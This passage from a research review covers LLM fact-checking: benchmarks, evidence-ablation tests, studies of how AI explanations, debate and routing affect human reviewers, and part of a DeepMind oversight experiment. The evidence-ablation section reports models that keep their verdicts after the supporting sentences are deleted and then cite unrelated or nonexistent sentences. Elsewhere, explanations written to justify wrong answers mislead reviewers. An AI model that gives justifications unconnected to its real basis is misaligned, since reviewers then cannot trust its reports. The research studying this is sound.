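The searched passages lowered the score far more than the annotators' passages raised it. Part of the 81.0 is probably memory, because the claims and their fact-checks were public long before Anthropic trained the model. Part of the fall to 38.1 may be reasonable caution. A model that receives irrelevant passages can fairly answer "not enough information", but that counts as an error if the label is "refuted". Letting the model search more than once raised the score on AVeriTeC, though it stayed far below the score with the annotators' passages.

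Accuracy on one subject also does not carry over to another. A system called SANCTUARY labelled 70% of biomedical claims correctly but only 37% of climate claims. A simple word-counting classifier that used no evidence labelled 60% of the climate claims correctly, apparently because many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims.

In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (January 2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on every stage of fact-checking. They took 400 claims, each requiring several facts to check, from two existing datasets with known labels, and ran the models on samples of these claims. Each model split a claim into parts, drew evidence from the top Google result, and wrote a verdict with a justification. Four of the models also served as a panel of judges, comparing outputs two at a time, but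 none could rate its own. The researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

The models differed more in handling evidence than in splitting claims. On splitting, the best and worst models were 289 Elo points apart, or odds of about 5 to 1 in a direct comparison. On evidence, the gap was 507 points, or about 19 to 1. But every model had only the title and snippet of one search result, so the evidence stage tested how well a model extracts and supplements facts more than how well it searches. The stages also aren't independent, because mistakes in splitting a claim carry over into later stages.

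Verdict accuracy ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. The more lasting result is that how good a model's fact-checking looked was often a poor guide to whether its verdicts were correct. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second for the overall quality of its fact-checking but got 55% of its verdicts right, while Llama 4 Maverick ranked twelfth and got 61% right. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a thorough explanation that the verdict is right. The quality rankings are also uncertain, because when five people judged 100 of the comparisons, the panel behind the rankings agreed with them on 75%.

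Lin and colleagues took the 85 claims that every model had labelled correctly and had a model rewrite them to mean the opposite. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. They suggest that the models may have seen some of the original claims in training. Some fall was likely anyway, because only the original claims had been selected for being labelled correctly by every model.

### Removing the evidence behind a verdict

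A model that can label most claims from memory may not be using the passages in front of it. In September 2026 Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by taking the evidence away:

1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a label (support, refute or not enough information) and the numbers of the sentences that justify it.
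2. The testers delete the sentences it cited and ask again about the same claim.
3. They repeat this until they have made four rounds of deletions.

One example is the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. If the only sentence that supports it is removed, a checker that relies on evidence should switch to "not enough information". Instead, models often kept the verdict and cited an unrelated sentence, cited nothing, or gave the number of a sentence that didn't exist.

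Deng and colleagues measure this with three scores. Let a₀ be the share of claims that the model labels correctly with all the evidence, and a_r the share that still get the original correct label after r rounds of deletions. Then

$$IS = 1-\frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad ER = 1-\frac{a_4}{a_0}, \qquad IO = 1-\frac{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4}{4}$$

IS (immediate sensitivity) measures a checker's response to the first deletion, ER (end-state retention) measures its state after the last, and IO (ideal offset) is the average over all four deletions. Despite the name, a high ER means that few verdicts remained. All three are close to 1 for a checker that stops giving a verdict once the evidence is gone.

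The table shows the results on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns give a₁ and a₄ as percentages of a₀.

| Model | Correct with all evidence | Remaining after one deletion | Remaining after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
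| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, proposed training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on claims with their evidence and correct labels, produced one of the most accurate models in the table. That model was also the least affected by losing the evidence, which a benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have shown.

A verdict that survives the first deletion isn't always a fault, since the document may contain a second sentence that supports the claim, but this is less likely to be the reason after four rounds. Deng and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity. On three of the four datasets, deleting evidence made the untrained Llama model's activity more like its activity when asked to judge from general knowledge alone, which fits the explanation that it fell back on memory. The problem was smaller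 outside FEVER. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the four untrained models had dropped at least 93% of their originally correct verdicts by the last round. All the models were small or cheap and dated from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown.

The result means that the passage shown beside a verdict may not be the reason for it. Suppose a checker marks the claim that the Velling Bridge reopened in March 2021 as supported, and cites the line about the ban on vehicles over 7.5 tonnes. A reviewer who assumes that the line led to the verdict may read too much into it, or may count the line and the verdict as two separate reasons to believe the claim. But the verdict may come from something the model learned in training, which could be out of date and which nobody can inspect. A reviewer who finds that the passage supports the claim can rely on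 the passage and doesn't need the verdict. Otherwise, the verdict has no visible support, even if it is true.

The proposed remedy, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), uses each training claim twice. The first time, the model sees the full set of sentences S and learns to return the correct label l* and the supporting sentences E*. The second time, the trainers remove E*, and the model learns to return "not enough information" (NEI) and cite nothing. Training minimises

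$$-\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S)\;-\;\log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S\setminus E^*)$$

where c is the claim. The second term penalises a model that holds on to its verdict. This works only if E* contains all the supporting sentences, because otherwise the model learns to ignore good evidence that the trainers left in by mistake. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models look for supporting sentences that the annotators had missed, and added those that a majority found.

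REAL transferred well to three sets of scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims. Trained on FEVER alone, the model also lost at least 92% of its correct verdicts on each set after one deletion. Deng and colleagues' statement that this did not reduce accuracy is true in comparison with the untrained model, but on the climate claims REAL scored 75% and ordinary fine-tuning 84%. Some of the ordinary model's advantage may come from correct answers from memory, which REAL is meant to suppress. The tests also left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information" before any deletion, so they don't show how well the trained model abstains when a search returns passages that are related to the claim but don't settle it.

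### Model reasons and expert reasons

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, August 2026) compared the reasoning of models and human experts on 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real study but misrepresents it. The experts' reasoning came from published reviews by Health Feedback, a fact-checking site. The models judged each claim with and without the full study. Ghafoor and colleagues broke each explanation into the reported findings, the mismatch with the claim, and the type of fallacy. They counted a model's reasoning as matching the expert's if it named the same fallacy for a similar reason.

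| Model | Called the claim incorrect, without the study | Called the claim incorrect, with the study | Correct verdict and reasoning that matched the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 75% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 45% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 73% | 16% |

All three models did worse when given the study. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, called 39% of the false claims correct with the study, compared with 13% without it. One possible reason is that a genuine study on the right subject makes a distorted claim look credible. Another is that the models had read the debunking articles in training, or tend to call health claims false. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because every claim in it is false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. The prompt also matters a great deal, since a shorter one cut GPT-5's score with the full study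 from 75% to 33%.

A model's reasoning can differ from an expert's without being wrong. On a claim about hydroxychloroquine, the expert pointed out a hasty generalisation, and the model found that too but added that the claim left out relevant evidence. Among explanations that led to the right verdict, Ghafoor and colleagues accepted between 80% and 87% of the models' separate lines of reasoning as either matching the expert's or being relevant, sufficient and grounded in the study. The same three models judged relevance and sufficiency, and a single author checked the grounding, knowing which model had produced each explanation. Still, a reviewer who sees one model-written explanation will often see only one of several possible objections to a claim, and not the one an expert would have raised.

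### Claims less than a day old

Most benchmarks use old claims, but fact-checkers often work on stories that broke the same morning. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested a system called RealTiCheck on both old and new claims. The system searches the web for news about a claim, has a language model compare the claim with what it finds, and combines the results into a verdict.

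On existing benchmark datasets with known labels, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so good results on a common label don't hide poor results on a rare one. Using only mainstream news raised macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents raised it by 14.7%, and doing both raised it by 19.1%.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all published within the previous 24 hours. The fact-checkers' verdicts, based on the evidence available at the time, served as the correct labels. When RealTiCheck required at least 75% of the evidence to support a claim before labeling it "supported", the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of those labels. When it required at least 25%, it found more of the supported claims and achieved its best balance of precision and recall for that label, an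 F1 of 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, its F1 was 0.87.

These are good results for such recent claims, but they cover only the "supported" label, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.81, which averages over all the labels. They also don't measure how many false claims the system would catch. The study also can't show whether RealTiCheck is better or worse than a professional, because it treats the professionals as correct by definition.

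General chatbots seem less dependable on breaking news. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 of them on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time. In a trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reporters questioned ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about a claim just before publishing an article on it. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, many of them about fake or mislabelled images. Full Fact didn't say how many questions the reporters asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI objected that access through a developer channel differs from what ordinary users see.

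Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They compared the replies with their own reference answers and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated figures and presented rules from one part of the UK as applying everywhere. Their answers also changed from one day to the next, which a benchmark that asks each question only once would miss.

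### Disputed labels, later evidence and readers

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels. A checker can lose points for catching something the annotator missed, or gain them by making the same mistake as the annotator. When two people relabelled a sample of the errors in Usmanova and colleagues' study, their agreement was only 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points between systems as noise. By that standard, the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact would be tied even without sampling error.

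Benchmark scores can also depend on when the test is run. In Full Fact's trial, several chatbots corrected themselves after the charity published its article, and some cited it. A checker that searches today's web for a claim from last year may likewise find the finished fact-check and copy its conclusion, so its score is weak evidence of how it would have done on the day the claim appeared. "Not enough evidence" may have been the right answer that day, but a benchmark with a label from a later investigation would mark it wrong.

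Benchmark scores also don't measure how verdicts affect readers. Two checkers with the same accuracy can have very different effects if one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes plausible ones. Hobbs and Hinson designed their system to limit false alarms because, they argue, people learn to ignore a checker that raises them. They may be right, but LLM-AggreFact can't test this because it doesn't involve anyone reading the verdicts.

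## Experiments: retrieved passages compared with AI explanations

Several experiments have measured how a checker's output affects readers by giving some people passages from a search and others explanations written by a language model. Explanations save time, but it is less clear whether they make people miss more errors. That depends partly on how often the explanations are wrong.

### Claims written to fool people

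Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, paid 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia pages in order to fool other people. Half were true, and each took at least two Wikipedia sentences to settle. Sixteen people worked in each of five conditions:

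1. The claim alone.
2. The claim and passages, which were the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search ranked highest.
3. The claim and an explanation, in which gpt-3.5-turbo gave a verdict and its reasons after reading the same ten paragraphs.
4. The claim and a two-sided explanation, with one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false.
5. The claim, the passages and the ordinary explanation.

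People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with retrieved passages and 74% with an AI explanation. They spent 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with an explanation. The passages averaged 188 words, so reading all ten would take nearly eight minutes at a typical reading speed. The screen showed only the first passage in full, and people had to click to open the others, so they probably skipped much of the text.

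The tie in accuracy hides a large difference. Si and colleagues sorted the claims by whether the model's verdict was right, and did so even for the groups that never saw it:

| What people saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

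When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help, which meets Jain and colleagues' strict definition of over-reliance. Passages didn't make people do worse, but they didn't help much on these claims either, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each figure in the last column is based on only about 70 judgements, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

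People who accepted a wrong explanation often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation stated that the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York was false, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave reviewers with fewer clues.

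Some of the model's mistakes began with the search. The ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to settle the claim in 81.5% of cases. The model was right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the others, so about 12 of its 44 mistakes were on claims where the search had missed something. For the other 32, the paragraphs contained all the needed sentences. A reviewer given the same paragraphs lacks the same sentences, and people who had the passages also did worse on claims where sentences were missing.

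The model's own verdicts were right 78% of the time. People who saw its explanation or the passages were more accurate than unaided people but less accurate than the model, so neither display produced complementarity. The model's lead was small, however, and with groups of 16 it could be due to chance. The claims may also have put people at a disadvantage, because their writers were trying to fool people, not models. Without the passages, the model scored 59.5%, almost the same as unaided people.

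OpenAI's 2023 model is outdated, so its 78% result doesn't show how well current checkers perform. How people respond to confident but wrong explanations may change more slowly than the models do.

### Adding passages to an explanation

A natural way to guard against misleading explanations is to show the passages next to them. Si and colleagues did this in their fifth condition, and also had the model cite particular passages for its arguments. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with passages alone, so the explanation no longer saved any time.

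When the model was wrong about a claim, people who saw both the passages and the explanation were 43% accurate, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation and 54% for people who saw only the passages. The difference between 43% and 35% could be chance. When the model was right, people who saw both did as well as people who saw only the explanation. Weighting these two results by how often the model was right gives an overall accuracy of about 77% for people who saw both. That is the highest of the five conditions, but Si and colleagues found no significant advantage over passages alone.

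When people who saw both the passages and the explanation overruled a wrong explanation, they usually said they had relied on the passages. When they rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason was that they had misread the evidence. For example, one person found only a couple of tours in the passages but still judged it true that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The explanation had listed the tours and said the evidence didn't support the claim.

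### Two-sided explanations

A two-sided explanation gives the reviewer an argument for each answer but no verdict. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this removed the over-reliance, and people were right on 56% of the claims the model had got wrong. But their accuracy on claims the model had got right fell from 87% to 73%, because they had to work out which argument to believe. Overall they would have scored about 69%, lower than the groups given passages or an ordinary explanation.

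A model can argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. In its paragraph against the claim, the model correctly wrote that he ranked fifth, but in its paragraph in favour, it repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Without the passages, a reader can't tell which paragraph reports the source accurately. In 42% of their comments, people said they had chosen the more convincing side. In another 27%, both paragraphs had ended up supporting the same answer because the model couldn't or didn't argue for the other one.

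In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each condition had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
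|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's full reasoning were just as accurate, and their sensitivity (d′) comes to about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.44 for the one-sided one. The two-sided explanation mainly made people more willing to reject an answer. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be chance. The experiment also had no condition with retrieved passages.

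Whether a two-sided explanation is worth using depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose that a one-sided explanation gains G percentage points of accuracy over a two-sided one when the checker is right, and loses L points when it is wrong. The two displays then give equal overall accuracy when the checker is right on a proportion

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

of the claims. In Si and colleagues' experiment G is 14 and L is 21, so p* is 60%. In Palod and colleagues' experiment they are about 6 and 11, and p* is about 64%. Two-sided explanations give higher overall accuracy when the checker is right less often than that, and one-sided explanations when it is right more often. The calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to a better or worse checker, which nobody tested here.

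This helps explain why the two-sided format does better in experiments on debate. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a person judges between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer only half the time, which is well below the crossing point. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with GPT-4o in these roles. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. When people had the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, half of them switched.

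Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges who heard a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of the debate group's rise may be chance, because that group began below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups finished about nine points apart.

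These results don't show that debate beats reading the sources or using a checker that is right on 80% of claims. Debate is also slow. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged about 11 minutes, four times as long as people took to judge a claim with Si and colleagues' passages.

### Checking answers against one document

People at work often check AI-written text against a single known document. For example, a researcher who uses AI to fill in a table from several articles needs to know whether each entry matches its article. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested 162 people on a task of this kind. They had a model, GPT-OSS-20B, read three popular-science articles about threatened animals and extract five answers from each, such as the study's location and main finding.

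All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers prompted the model for plausible but wrong alternatives and mixed them in so that about 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong. One wrong answer gave "Alberta, Canada" as the location for an article about a Scottish bird. These errors are cruder than the single altered detail that automated checkers often miss.

Each person judged 15 answers with one of three aids: the full article as a PDF, the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, or an explanation from GPT-OSS-20B.

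| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in acceptance rate were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. A perfect reviewer would have accepted 70% of the answers. People shown the explanation accepted too many, and people shown the three paragraphs accepted slightly too few.

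Irons and colleagues report that people with explanations were clearly the worst at detecting wrong answers. The table gives a rough idea of how much worse. Accepting a correct answer raises accuracy and acceptance equally, so the gap between the two depends only on the wrong answers. If A is accuracy, C is the share of answers accepted and w is the share of wrong answers accepted, then

$$A - C = 0.3\,(1-2w)$$

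Assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong in every group, people with the full article caught about 74% of the wrong answers and accepted about 91% of the correct ones. People with the three paragraphs caught about 81% and accepted about 84%, while people with the explanation caught about 40% and accepted about 98%. So people caught about twice as many errors with the three paragraphs as with the explanation, but they also rejected about one correct answer in six.

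People with explanations were no less confident in their judgements than the others. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, though not in the explanations themselves. Irons and colleagues connect their results with a theory from automation research that automating decisions is riskier than automating search.

The aids made little difference to accuracy on short answers, such as the location or the technology used. On answers that drew on more of the article, such as a list of threats or a summary of the findings, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with three paragraphs, but that difference wasn't significant. On these longer answers, people with explanations accepted even more than the other groups did, while people with three paragraphs rejected more. Three paragraphs may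 not contain everything a summary draws on, and perhaps people rejected answers when they couldn't find support. Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

The prompt for the explanations told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Participants, however, were told that the explanation came from a different AI that would check the answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct. They therefore expected an impartial check, but often read an argument in favor of the answer. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations but don't say how many there were.

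The prompt probably explains much of the low detection rate. A real checker tests whether the source supports the answer, and would flag many of the wrong ones. If it caught 77% of them, as Hobbs and Hinson's system did with unsupported claims on LLM-AggreFact, and reviewers reacted like Si and colleagues' participants, who judged correctly 87% of the time when the explanation was right and 35% when it was wrong, reviewers would catch about 75% of the wrong answers. That is close to the 74% they caught with the full article. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different tasks.

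A prompt that demands a justification makes wrong explanations more frequent, but it doesn't account for the whole problem. Si and colleagues asked their model the open question of whether the claim was true, and its wrong explanations still misled people.

The results also come only from people who looked at the help they were given. Irons and colleagues discarded a person's responses to an article if the person had opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers, or had never opened the PDF. They replaced anyone whose responses to two or more articles were discarded. Real users can accept an answer without opening anything. Professional curators, who have more at stake than crowdworkers, might check more carefully.

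### Evidence available to everyone

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants access to the evidence and varied the explanation. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. The AI, Qwen2.5-14B, was wrong on four of the eight claims.

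People followed the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. On the wrong verdicts, the rates were 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the certainty and 35.5% with none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of Warren's co-authors, reports that these differences were not significant. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. It also used only four wrong verdicts, and other mistakes might have been harder to spot.

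Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Earlier studies had found that few people follow links to sources, but in this experiment the documents opened beside the verdict. Explanations made people less likely to open every document: 83% of those without an explanation did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Some people evidently used the explanation as a substitute for at least part of the evidence.

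Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept the explanations from causing over-reliance. Their experiment can't test this, because nobody worked without access to the evidence. The explanations, which quoted the evidence and showed how each part affected the result, might have been harmless anyway, or the four mistakes might have been easy to notice. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need groups with and without evidence, and with and without an explanation.

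In Sun's experiment, people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they didn't. The evidence may not have caused this difference, because people chose when to use it. Someone who already doubts a verdict has more reason to open the documents, so the doubt could explain both the reading and the disagreement. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", and people who trusted the AI less also reported using the evidence more. The figures also combine correct and incorrect verdicts, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

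The response options make these results harder to compare with those of other experiments. In a pilot, participants had to say whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the options to "use AI prediction" and "do more research", and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People could choose "do more research" because they had found the AI's mistake or merely because they were unsure, so declining a wrong verdict was easier than giving the right answer, which Si and colleagues required. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that people may not need a verdict when they have the documents in front of them and no time limit.

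### Speed against error detection

People took 60% less time with explanations than with passages in Si and colleagues' experiment, and 23% less in Irons and colleagues'. The amount of text is a likely reason for the difference, since the first experiment offered ten paragraphs and the second three. A designer who wants to save reviewers' time could therefore start by showing less text. Warren and colleagues didn't report times for each group, but their participants opened fewer documents when they had an explanation.

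The same crossing-point formula can be used to compare overall accuracy with passages and explanations. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people shown an explanation were 8 points more accurate than people shown passages when the model was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, so the two displays would give equal accuracy if the model were right about 70% of the time. Irons and colleagues' figures imply that three paragraphs and an explanation give equal accuracy when about 74% of the answers are correct. With more accurate AI, explanations would give higher overall accuracy in both experiments, but people who relied on them would still miss more of the AI's mistakes. If missing an error is much worse than rejecting something correct, passages can remain the better choice even when the AI's accuracy is well above 74%.

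The experiments differ on whether the time saved makes up for the missed errors. The next table estimates what a reviewer would get done in an hour at the speeds and accuracies above. An AI mistake is a wrong verdict in Si and colleagues' experiment and a wrong answer in Irons and colleagues'.

| Per hour | Si: passages | Si: explanation | Irons: three paragraphs | Irons: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
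| Items judged | 24 | 59 | 109 | 142 |
| AI mistakes caught | 2.8 | 4.6 | 26 | 17 |
| AI mistakes missed | 2.4 | 8.5 | 6 | 25 |

Faster work more than made up for the lower detection rate in Si and colleagues' experiment, but not in Irons and colleagues' experiment, because there the explanation saved less time and halved the share of errors caught. Counting errors caught per hour can also make hasty work look better than it is. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 59 claims would catch more of the model's mistakes than the people who read its explanations, but would also overturn half of its correct verdicts.

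The studies disagree more sharply about whether explanations cause over-reliance at all. Si and colleagues and Irons and colleagues found that people were much worse at detecting errors when they saw explanations, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists further studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI whether or not it was right. Warren and colleagues found no effect. The results may differ partly because of what each comparison group saw. Si and colleagues compared people who read passages without a verdict with people who saw a verdict with reasons. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the verdict and only the reasons varied. Both results make sense if the verdict itself causes most of the over-reliance. Palod and colleagues' figures fit this reading, since adding a one-sided explanation to an answer already on view raised acceptance of wrong answers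 by only four points. None of these experiments tested the idea directly by giving everyone the same passages and showing only some people a verdict without reasons.

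## The Google DeepMind experiment: ten conditions for human fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct experimental comparison of showing reviewers evidence and showing them verdicts. Different groups of reviewers judged the same sentences with different combinations of the researchers' checker's search results, evidence, explanations, verdicts and confidence. The researchers also tested routing, which uses the checker's verdict when its confidence is high and a person's judgment otherwise.

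In the July 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, given before there were results to report, Bridgers (2024) explained why the team had chosen fact-checking. The task is already hard for people, and its answers are more objective than ratings of quality. The reviewers were worse at it than the checker, which was worse than expert fact-checkers, so the team could see whether reviewers and checker together came closer to the experts.

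### The sentences and the checker

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Reviewers saw the user's question and the full answer, with one sentence to check. A typical sentence was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The researchers dropped a sentence if any of the three thought it contained nothing to check.

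The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on examples of fact-checking that people had written out step by step. It followed the usual steps, searching the web for evidence for and against each claim and passing a sentence only if every claim in it passed. It also selected verbatim quotations and wrote an explanation for each claim. A separate program discarded any output that broke the required format, for example by misquoting a search result.

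The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, and on average about 33 of the outputs passed the format test. They took the most common verdict among those as the checker's verdict, and the share of them that agreed with it as the checker's confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 50%. The checker's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

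Reviewers who received help saw only one of these outputs. The researchers chose it from those that gave the majority verdict, using a reward model trained on people's preferences between outputs. When the checker got a sentence wrong, these reviewers therefore saw a wrong output that people were likely to find good.

### Routing without assistance

The researchers recruited reviewers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In the first wave, 475 people judged the whole test set without the checker's help, though they could search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and reviewers rated about 25 sentences an hour. The researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", and "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

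| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 75.1% |
| Majority of reviewers | 80.6% |
| Checker | 87.7% |
| Checker, or the reviewers' majority if its confidence is 62% or less | 89.3% |

An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority of reviewers, which is still below the checker. Routing did better than either, and its lead over the checker was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

The routing rule sent 280 sentences to people. The reviewers' majority was right on 71.3% of them and the checker on 60.5%, a net gain of about 30 sentences. Over the whole set that comes to

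$$\frac{280}{1918}\,(0.713-0.605)\approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. The checker was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences, but it still made about 125 mistakes there that the routing rule kept from reviewers. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have stopped at about 93.5%.

The gain also took a lot of reviewer time. At the reviewers' average speed, 5.5 ratings for each of 280 sentences take about 61 hours, or two hours for each extra correct label. Having people rate everything would take about 420 hours and give a worse result than using the checker alone.

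Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because accuracy was highest around that point on the same 1,918 sentences. Picking the best of many thresholds on the test data tends to exaggerate the gain, and the gain was only 30 sentences, so even a small exaggeration matters. They call the lack of separate data for setting the threshold a key limitation. However, routing beat the checker over a range of thresholds below 74%, so the result does not depend on one threshold. In a later wave, the best thresholds for the unaided and evidence groups were also between 62% and 70%. But that wave reused the same sentences and checker outputs, so only the human ratings were new.

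Calibration gives a better reason to expect some gain elsewhere. When the checker's outputs split almost evenly between two verdicts, its majority verdict is little better than chance, and reviewers need only beat that, though how often they will on other material is uncertain. In later studies of more varied tasks, with thresholds set on separate data, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained 0.4 points from routing (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026), and Shi, Christ and colleagues gained nothing on average (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026).

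### The ten conditions

The next wave tested what to show people when the checker's confidence is low. Ten separate groups, one without help and nine each with a different display, judged the 611 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 75% or less. The results below cover only the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less.

Jain and colleagues illustrate the full output with a sentence about strawberries being a good source of vitamin C:

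- The search results list each query, such as "recommended daily value of vitamin c", with links and snippets.
- The evidence consists of three quotations. One gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, one gives the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg, and one gives a range of 5 to 50 mg for the same weight.
- The explanation splits the sentence into two claims and compares 58.8 mg with 40 mg.
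- The verdict is "accurate", for each claim and for the sentence.
- The confidence is "high (95%)".

The explanation leaves out the range of 5 to 50 mg. At the bottom of that range, 100 g of strawberries would supply an eighth of the daily requirement.

The table shows how often individual reviewers were right. Jain and colleagues report many of the comparisons only as regression coefficients, so the figures marked "about" are those coefficients converted into percentages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without help.

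| What reviewers saw | Correct overall | Correct where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 62–65% |
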